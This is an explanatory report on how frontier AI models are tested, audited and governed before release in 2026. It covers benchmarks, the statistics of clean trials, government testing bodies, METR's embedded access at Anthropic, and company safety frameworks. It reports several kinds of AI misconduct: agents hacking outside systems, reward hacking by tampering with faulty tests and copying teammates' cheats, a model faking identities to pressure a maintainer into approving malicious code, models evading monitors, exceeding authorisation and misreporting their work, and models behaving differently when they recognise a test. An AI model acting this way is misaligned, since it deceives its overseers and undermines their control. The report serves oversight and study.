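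OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the day Epoch's results came out, and published a comparison with the opposite result. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional assignments. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. The two models also ran at different reasoning settings. Even without those differences, both results could be correct, since "professional work" can mean many things and each test samples only a little of it.

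The exact size of Epoch's gap is uncertain. With 11 tasks, as in October, one lucky attempt that lifted a task's score from 40% to 95% would raise a model's average by five points. The results may also reflect Epoch's own tastes. But if a benchmark index scores two models about equally and one does noticeably better at a real job, the index is weak evidence about that job. Hong and colleagues suggest three reasons for such gaps: benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, they often aim to separate new models from old ones rather than from people, and developers sometimes train models towards the benchmark.

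None of this makes the models safe. Epoch allowed one attempt and no help because it wanted to know whether it could hand over the work. A patient criminal would notice the output limit, fix it and run the experiment again. A benchmark score can therefore understate what a determined person could do with a model, even when it overstates the model's usefulness as an employee.

### Can it, would it, and can someone make it?

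The 50-program test and Epoch's tasks measure ability. Models now reach the maximum score on some ability tests. OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and has reached the limit of what the test can measure. A perfect score is strong evidence that the ability exists, but it doesn't show how far the ability extends.

Tests of tendency measure what a model does when it has a choice. Testers give an agent a goal and a rule that makes the goal harder to reach, then count how often it breaks the rule. OpenAI designed a new test of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, based on the July 2026 incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. ShellBench measures more ordinary lapses. UA.News reports that agents tested on it broke at least one safety requirement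 in 15.7% of attempts. In a task about handing over a laptop, they failed to spot and conceal a confidential access token 18.6% of the time. About a tenth of the attempts that got the right result also broke a safety requirement, which a test of task success alone would have missed. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes good behaviour during testing less reassuring.

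Tests of safeguards measure how well refusals, filters and access limits hold up against someone trying to get past them. Testers play the attacker, for instance by rewording a forbidden request or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. These tests need to be separate from tests of ability, as Anthropic's latest models show. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and comes with every paid subscription, while organisations that develop cybersecurity or biomedical applications can apply for Mythos. A tester should use Mythos to learn what the model can do, because Fable's refusals would hide some of its ability, and attack Fable to learn what a member of the public could get out of it.

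A developer can learn very little from passing a safeguard test if users can remove the safeguards after release. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, give the example of Meta's Llama 3, an open-weight model. Meta tested how readily it complied with requests for harmful content, but the tests didn't account for how cheaply anyone who downloaded the model could remove its safeguards with further training.

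Once a model reliably passes the ability tests, its developer can't argue that it is safe because it is incapable. The argument for release then depends on the model's tendencies and safeguards, and in tests of these, rare failures matter much more than the average score.

### What 3,000 clean trials allow

Suppose testers give an agent 3,000 chances to leak a customer's password, and it never does. Let p be the probability that it leaks the password on any one occasion. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no leaks in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening:

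(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, this gives:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If customers use the agent a million times a day, there could be up to 1,000 leaks a day. The true number may be far lower, perhaps zero, but these trials can't establish that. To bring the bound down to one leak a day, the testers would need about three million clean trials. One leak among the original 3,000 would raise the bound to only about 0.16% and would give the engineers something to fix.

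Whether 1,000 failures a day is acceptable depends on the kind of failure. A company could tolerate 1,000 badly formatted invoices but not 1,000 leaked passwords, and even one case of real help with a biological weapon might be too many. Developers cannot realistically run enough trials to rule out one failure among hundreds of millions of uses, so they need other barriers against harms that severe.

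The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Ordinary customers bring long conversations and strange files that testers never thought of, and attackers search for whatever works. Suppose one prompt in ten million gets past a safeguard. Testers who sample prompts at random will almost certainly miss it, but once an attacker finds it and posts it online, thousands of people can use it, and the safeguard will fail every time.

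The assumption that trials are independent can fail just as easily. If the testers wrote 30 situations and reworded each one 100 times, they might have closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000. Thirty trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%. The assumption is even less reliable when agents can read each other's work, because one agent's failure can cause the next.

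### When one agent's cheating spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. They were told not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, or report the problem. It could also cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

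When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file listing each teammate's code from the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no example to copy, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. Tests for cheating could therefore produce very different results depending on how the instructions are worded.

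Catching cheats only partly prevented later ones. Vaid had an AI reviewer read the submissions, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents could still see the rejected code, and 59 of 172 cheated. Telling agents in a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. This may be partly because agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass.

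In a larger experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds when the planted honest agents stayed silent. When the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the share reached only 12%.

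On a second problem, only the planted agents cheated across 3,055 observations. The formula above doesn't apply to these observations, because the agents worked in connected networks and Vaid counted them again in each round. Applying it anyway would give an upper bound of about 0.1%, for the same model and the same kind of task that had produced 30% cheating. The observations came from the agents in only four networks, over four rounds. Even if each network counted as one independent trial, four trials with no cheating by the other agents would give an upper bound of about 53%. A tester who chose only the second problem would have been badly misled despite the large sample.

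The experiments have limits. About 80% of the agents used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how often one would appear in an ordinary workplace. Language models also made the final judgment on suspected cheats, though they applied a narrow definition and an automatic detector had flagged the code first. Models also differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That result may not hold everywhere, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

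Still, the basic comparison is hard to dismiss. The same model, under the same rule against cheating, behaved very differently depending on the contents of a shared file. Tests of single agents miss effects like this. Vaid recommends letting agents see other agents' graded work during evaluations. A developer can't anticipate every way that customers will combine agents, but it can try a few common arrangements, plant a bad example in each and measure how far it spreads.

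### Standards for the tests themselves

Paskov and colleagues propose four standards for evaluations of general-purpose models, partly to help the EU enforce its testing requirements.

The first is *internal validity*, which means the result should be true of the test setting and not a product of sloppy method. They cite a test made up of scientific questions that gave noticeably different results across ten runs. Testers can reduce such problems by choosing the sample size and statistical tests in advance, randomising the order of questions and checking that the test material was not in the training data.

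*External validity* is how far the result carries over outside the test. To strengthen it, Paskov and colleagues want a clear definition of the risk, help from experts in the field, strong elicitation and a written account of how the test differs from real conditions. In the hospital example, testers might ask people who defend hospital networks which parts of an attack the 50 programs leave out.

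*Reproducibility* means another tester with the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results. *Portability* means different institutions can run the test on their own computers without weeks of engineering. Shared testing software helps, such as Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute).

These standards can conflict. The simplest way to make a test reproducible is to publish all of it, but then the questions may end up in the next model's training data, and a test about weapons could teach readers something dangerous. Paskov and colleagues suggest secure release, which would let approved testers see the material without making it public. They also warn that rigid standards could do harm in a field that changes quickly, and propose an EU taskforce of independent researchers to keep updating them.

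If officials have to prioritize, external validity probably deserves most of their effort, but it is also the hardest to turn into a checklist. A standards body could easily write good rules on random seeds and file formats for tests that have little to do with the harms people fear.

### Is it enough to improve the decision?

A sceptic can accept all these standards and still object that tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. A model that writes a working attack has that ability, even if later attempts fail. If a model fails to write one, the testers may have given up too early. Programmers have long said, similarly, that testing can find bugs in software but can't show that none remain. On this view, a developer that cites clean results as proof of safety is claiming more than its evidence supports.

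The usual reply is that someone has to decide whether to release the model even without proof, and a test is worthwhile if it improves that decision. Suppose, as a made-up example, that experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. Their test detects the ability 80% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it is absent. After a positive result, the probability rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or about 67%. After a negative result, it falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.72), or about 5%. Neither result proves whether the model has the ability, but a sensible developer would treat the two cases very differently.

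Now suppose that the testers elicited the model badly, so the test detects the ability only 30% of the time. A clean result then lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 20% to just 16%. A developer that still believes the test catches 80% of cases will put the probability at about a third of that. The test can then make the developer's decision worse by leading it to drop precautions it would otherwise have kept.

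The reply is right about what tests are for, but it depends on knowing how often they miss something, and that rate is seldom available. Developers could start to estimate it by returning to a model some months after release and recording what users and researchers got it to do that the original testers hadn't. Even a well-measured miss rate of 5% may be too high when the feared harm is a large loss of life. A developer would then need safeguards that work even if the tests wrongly found no danger.

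## Who checks what developers say about their own models?

Developers run most of the tests on their own models and report the results themselves. This is practical because they have the models, including versions that the public never sees, along with the training records and most of the people who understand the models. But they also face pressure from investors, competitors and launch dates, and they can mislead people without lying, for example by stopping tests once the results look good or by choosing the more favorable of two defensible interpretations.

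In February 2026, for example, Anthropic published a report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit whose name stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, reviewed the argument using non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The risk may still have been very low, but few readers without METR's expertise and access to that material could have judged how serious the gap in the argument was.

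### Four kinds of checker

An internal team has the best access. Its members can read the training logs, question the engineers and rerun a test the same afternoon. But they can't easily overrule the executives they work for. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

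A government institute that tests AI models doesn't need the developer's money, and its staff can use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. A government can also give itself the legal power to act on what its testers find. However, the institute must compete with AI companies for the same few experts, usually on civil-service pay, and its political superiors may prefer a particular result.

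Paid auditors get access by contract, but their weakness is that the developer usually picks them. If a model's controls have a serious flaw and each of three auditing firms has a 20% chance of missing it, a developer that hires one at random has a 20% chance of getting a wrongly clean report. If the developer first gets informal opinions from all three and hires the most favourable, it will get a clean report whenever at least one firm misses the flaw. The chance of this is 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49%, if the firms' errors are independent. None of the firms has to be dishonest for this to happen. An auditor's main power is to refuse to sign, which matters only if a customer, an insurer or a law such as Illinois's requires a signature.

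Independent researchers can publish freely about a public model, and bad publicity sometimes leads the developer to fix a problem. But most researchers have only the same access as customers, and the developer can close their accounts.

METR is somewhere between an auditor and a researcher. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although the companies it works with give it access and free tokens, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It therefore risks less by annoying a company than a paid auditor does, but it could not do much of its work if every frontier developer denied it access.

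### What different levels of access can verify

A developer may claim that its monitoring catches agents that try to get around their limits. Someone with access only to the public product can tempt the agent to misbehave and see whether it does, but learns almost nothing about the monitoring because only the company sees the alerts.

Checkers who can test a model before its release, with its safeguards reduced, can find out whether it is able to get around its limits at all, while there is still time to delay the launch. US government testers often receive models in this form, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

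A checker can learn more by reading a model's raw reasoning, the working text it writes before it answers. This text can reveal that an agent behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested, although a model can also recognise a test without writing that down. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, along with the raw reasoning those models produced.

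To settle the claim about monitoring, the checker still needs internal records showing how many alarms went off, how many of them a person investigated, and which agents the monitor didn't cover. Seeing documents before and after the company edits them also helps. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge whether the cuts hid anything important.

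Outside evaluators get the deepest access when they work inside the company and attack its systems directly. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did this at OpenAI for three weeks and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored OpenAI's internal agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

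Deeper access also makes it harder to publish, so the checkers with the best evidence are often the least free to share it. A checker who has seen how a company trains its models knows things competitors would pay for, and no developer will give access to someone who might leak them. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed.

### The government testers

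The main US testing body, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the start of 2026. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow its staff to test models before and after release, including in classified settings, and allow specialists from other agencies to take part.

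By then, according to NIST, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. That is a lot for a small office. But NIST didn't give the results in the announcement or say whether any developer changed its plans because of them.

Chris Fall, the center's director quoted in the May announcement, had resigned by 21 July after three months in the job, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story from November, adds that Fall's predecessor had lasted only days. The head of the parent institute is now also the center's acting director. The center gets $10 million a year. It has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why.

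Two former officials also told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen, but even a better-funded center would be of limited use as a public check if it couldn't publish unwelcome results.

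The center, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), still produces some public work. In October it and two security agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing. These include using independent external auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The center also worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it, and they usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. This work is useful, but it doesn't replace the missing reports, which would let outsiders compare a developer's claims with the government's results.

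The White House is also keeping secret its framework for reviewing frontier models before release. It discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August but had no plans to publish it, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Developers could train on test questions, so there is a good case for hiding those. The case for hiding the procedure is much weaker, because outsiders then can't tell whether the review a model passed was demanding.

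Testing is officially voluntary for companies. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that it is voluntary in name only because the administration used export controls against Anthropic, which other developers will read as a threat. If so, the government has more power over developers than the agreements give it. But the White House holds that power and may use it for reasons that have little to do with what the testers found.

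Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the American center's budget, which would be roughly $80 million a year. According to Anthropic's account, as reported by Bot Mutiny, Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities during one of the institute's recent tests and used them to pressure a real software maintainer on GitHub, a code-sharing site, into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. Outside testers have to contain a model as carefully as its developer does, so they need money and engineers as well as good questions.

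### Four layers and no named auditor

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is the broadest promise of outside checking so far. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

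1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and unintended hacking.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

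A company's monitor, which belongs to the first layer, might silently skip agents started from one tool. The internal team should notice the missing logs, but if it doesn't, the external auditor might. The board committee gives the auditor someone to tell other than the executives who run the monitor.

The accord leaves out most of what would make the third layer comparable between companies. It names no auditor and sets no common method, so one company could give a team three months with its logs while another paid a consultant to read its policies, and both could truthfully report an external audit. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. The accord creates no legal duties and nobody enforces it, though its text allows that governments might one day turn the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According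 to Basu, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei stressed that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

Anthropic has taken the clearest public step since then. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees were working in its offices with company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the access as equal to an employee's. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. It isn't clear that the accord led to this step, because Anthropic presents its embedded evaluators as part of its own commitment to pacing frontier development.

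### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had already been at Anthropic for two months on a separate project, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new AI. The project gives the public an unusually detailed example of deep outside access. The speedup matters for oversight because faster development leaves less time to notice and fix problems before the next, stronger model arrives.

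The work ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi), which quotes the report at length, says METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, staff surveys, figures on code output and internal forecasts. METR also held about 15 interviews, though these excluded particularly sensitive topics. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance. METR was checking Anthropic's conclusions against Anthropic's records, so it would have had trouble noticing an error in those records.

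METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup.

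It was right not to rely on the staff's own impressions. In informal polls on the company's Slack, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, but someone can write code 12 times faster and still spend most of the week waiting for a training run.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. The public sentence could be true and still mislead readers, and only someone who had read both versions could have caught the problem.

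In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can check only some of what developers say about their own models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Outsiders can run the released models themselves, but thezvi notes that someone looking only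 at those models could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace. The case for a lasting change depends heavily on models that outsiders can't run.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would also show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks METR was worried about. That argument is reasonable, but Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redaction was for safety rather than business.

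One way around this is to let someone who is bound to secrecy but not chosen by Anthropic read the full report, which is about 100 pages long. thezvi suggests that Congress should subpoena it. A government testing institute would be a more natural choice, since its staff already handle classified material, but the American one has no permanent head.

The assessment also depended on Anthropic's goodwill. Midway through, according to Bot Mutiny, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion on it. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. METR deserves credit for disclosing all this. The dropped check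 is the most troubling, because a company that can withdraw a question halfway has a lot of control over what an outsider finds.

### Trust but verify

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an approach that combines company expertise with outside checks. Its main example is California's SB 53. Companies know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies then get the means to verify the companies' claims. Rules written too early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The approach is meant to deal with this dilemma, since disclosure and verification produce some of that evidence in the meantime.

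They mostly advise California on choices it has to make at the start, such as which companies to cover, how detailed the safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. They also want the state to increase the supply of capable evaluators, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

A company's commitments must be detailed enough for someone to verify them. An auditor can do very little with a promise to "monitor agents appropriately". If the framework commits the company to having a person review every high-severity alarm within 24 hours, the auditor can use the logs to count how many were reviewed on time. Companies may respond by promising only what is easy to count, so the auditor should also be free to report that a company kept every promise and still has a dangerous gap.

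Experts have supported outside audits for some time. In 2024 Risto Uuk and colleagues surveyed 76 experts for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asking about 27 possible measures. Three stood out: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, third-party audits before a model's release, and risk assessments before release. The survey records what experts expected to work, as there were few audits of frontier models to judge by at the time. A regulator also can't use it to judge whether a particular auditor is competent.

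### Captured or out of their depth?

People who worry about audits tend to fear that the auditor is too close to the company to report bad news or knows too little about the field to find problems. Reducing one risk often increases the other, because most people who could examine a frontier model have worked for a developer or could easily get a job at one. For example, one writer of the Carnegie report has since moved to Anthropic and another to the California Office of Emergency Services, while a member of its advisory group is now at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that these moves affected the report's advice, and a strict ban on such moves would shrink an already small pool of experts.

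A hypothetical expert with a conflict of interest might find 80% of serious flaws but report only half of them, while a less skilled outsider finds 30% and reports them all. The expert discloses 40% of the flaws, and so does better on a simple count. But the expert will probably withhold the findings that would hurt the company most, such as a reason to postpone a launch. A later tester may also discover the flaws the outsider missed, whereas a finding that someone suppressed in a private meeting may leave no record.

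Who should do the checking depends on the purpose of the check. A company that wants to find and repair faults should hire the most skilled people available, and even unpublished findings can lead to repairs. A regulator or customer who wants to know whether the company's claims are true needs someone who would tell them if the claims were false. The accord's external auditor is supposed to do both jobs, and the company will probably care more about finding and repairing faults.

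Some arrangements reduce capture without much loss of auditors' skill. Developers could pay into a common fund from which a regulator assigns auditors. In the earlier example, that would bring the chance of a wrongly clean report back down from 49% to 20%. The auditor and the developer could agree on the questions in advance and publish the list, so the developer couldn't drop one unnoticed. Auditors could also insist on the same right as METR to disclose when redactions affect their findings.

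An auditor's skill is harder to judge from outside. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said of METR's new access that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, EconoTimes reported. A regulator could measure skill by having a developer plant known faults in a copy of its monitoring system, without telling the auditor where they are. If the auditor found seven out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would be roughly 40% to 89%. That range is wide, but it would give the regulator a rough idea of how much to trust a clean report from the same auditor.

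## Who decides whether a model is released, and to whom?

At most frontier companies, executives decide whether to release a model. An outside evaluator can tell the company that its evidence is weak but can't stop the launch. The executives decide under a safety framework, a set of rules that the company wrote for itself. It lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for, sets thresholds for them, and describes the safeguards a model needs once it crosses a threshold. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 left a fairly detailed public record of a framework in use.

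### From test result to launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

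On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might be that capable. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, but its training data might have included the benchmark's flaws. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), engineers therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser test, it worked out how to run commands on the host computer when someone opened a web file. OpenAI concluded that Astra was the first of its models to cross the Critical threshold.

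A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as before release. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be sufficient at that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, and the company held back its largest planned run until 28 August. But smaller-scale training continued, including some on Astra, and OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating only on 1 September, when the new safeguards were largely in place. Read strictly, the framework required a complete halt from 7 August, though a looser reading is that suspicion alone didn't require one. The framework would be stronger if it covered the weeks between suspicion and confirmation, when a company has the most reason to delay confirming bad news.

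The safeguards had to stop both criminals and Astra itself from doing harm. When OpenAI tested ways of getting around the models' refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The filters and account checks have to catch the remaining 8.5%. To test whether Astra would do harm on its own, OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

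OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, then recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and disclosed its remaining weaknesses the same day. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. So OpenAI released a more dangerous model that was also harder to monitor, on the grounds that it behaved better and had stronger safeguards. That decision may have been reasonable, but it depended on OpenAI's own judgment of whether the improvements outweighed the added risks.

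A few weeks later, OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, the day before its annual developer conference. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*. The timing was probably embarrassing, so the cancellation is better evidence that the process works than approved launches are.

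### Who can say yes

Under the 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that helps choose the board. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each launch, but it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

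OpenAI has since added more checkpoints. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before outsiders get access. It is less firm about who does the reviewing, saying only that the advisory group "may" review the company's determinations. OpenAI also plans to revise the 2025 framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

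Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves approval to an "appropriate governance function". In a separate report on its AI work, Google (2026) says that a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the framework, describes the new version as an improvement but calls its governance section thin. That criticism seems fair, because the section is only one paragraph, in which Google says it has clearly assigned responsibilities but doesn't say to whom.

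*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a demanding test for such arrangements. Each company would have to name the person responsible for a decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, publish figures such as how many decisions changed after a challenge, and show that someone has used or tested the power to stop. Anthropic identifies its decision-makers well, and OpenAI can point to a cancelled launch. None of the three frameworks gives an outsider a veto.

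### What they can waive

All three companies allow themselves to take competitors into account. The argument is that a model adds little marginal risk if a rival's model already gives criminals the same ability.

Google can count this in favour of a release when it assesses the risk of misuse. It can also accept weaker protection for a model's weights if similar models are no better protected, or if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights exceed the risks. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

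Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was stricter than its current one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first policy committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with a policy that separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it doesn't commit to doing the latter on its own. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that this broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

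Anthropic still makes some conditional promises about what it will do if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research. If no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches them. It promises only to "strongly consider" pausing in the most likely case, which is between these two, with rivals close behind and nobody sure how careful they are.

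The marginal argument is often correct for a single release, but the releases add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one careless launch raises the yearly chance of a disastrous attack from 1% to 3%. If ten more companies then release similar models and each adds 0.3 percentage points, the chance rises to 6%, even though each of the ten could truthfully say it had added very little. One careless company could also give these three developers a reason to be less cautious.

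Anthropic's policy protects against this better. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report, and the company must acknowledge when it thinks a model's risk is high in absolute terms. None of these waivers cancels a legal duty. OpenAI, for example, covers legal compliance in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

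### From internal use to open weights

Deciding to release a model also means deciding who gets it. The main options differ in how much the developer can still change if that decision turns out to be wrong.

| Option | Who has access | What the developer can still change | What it can't take back |
|---|---|---|---|
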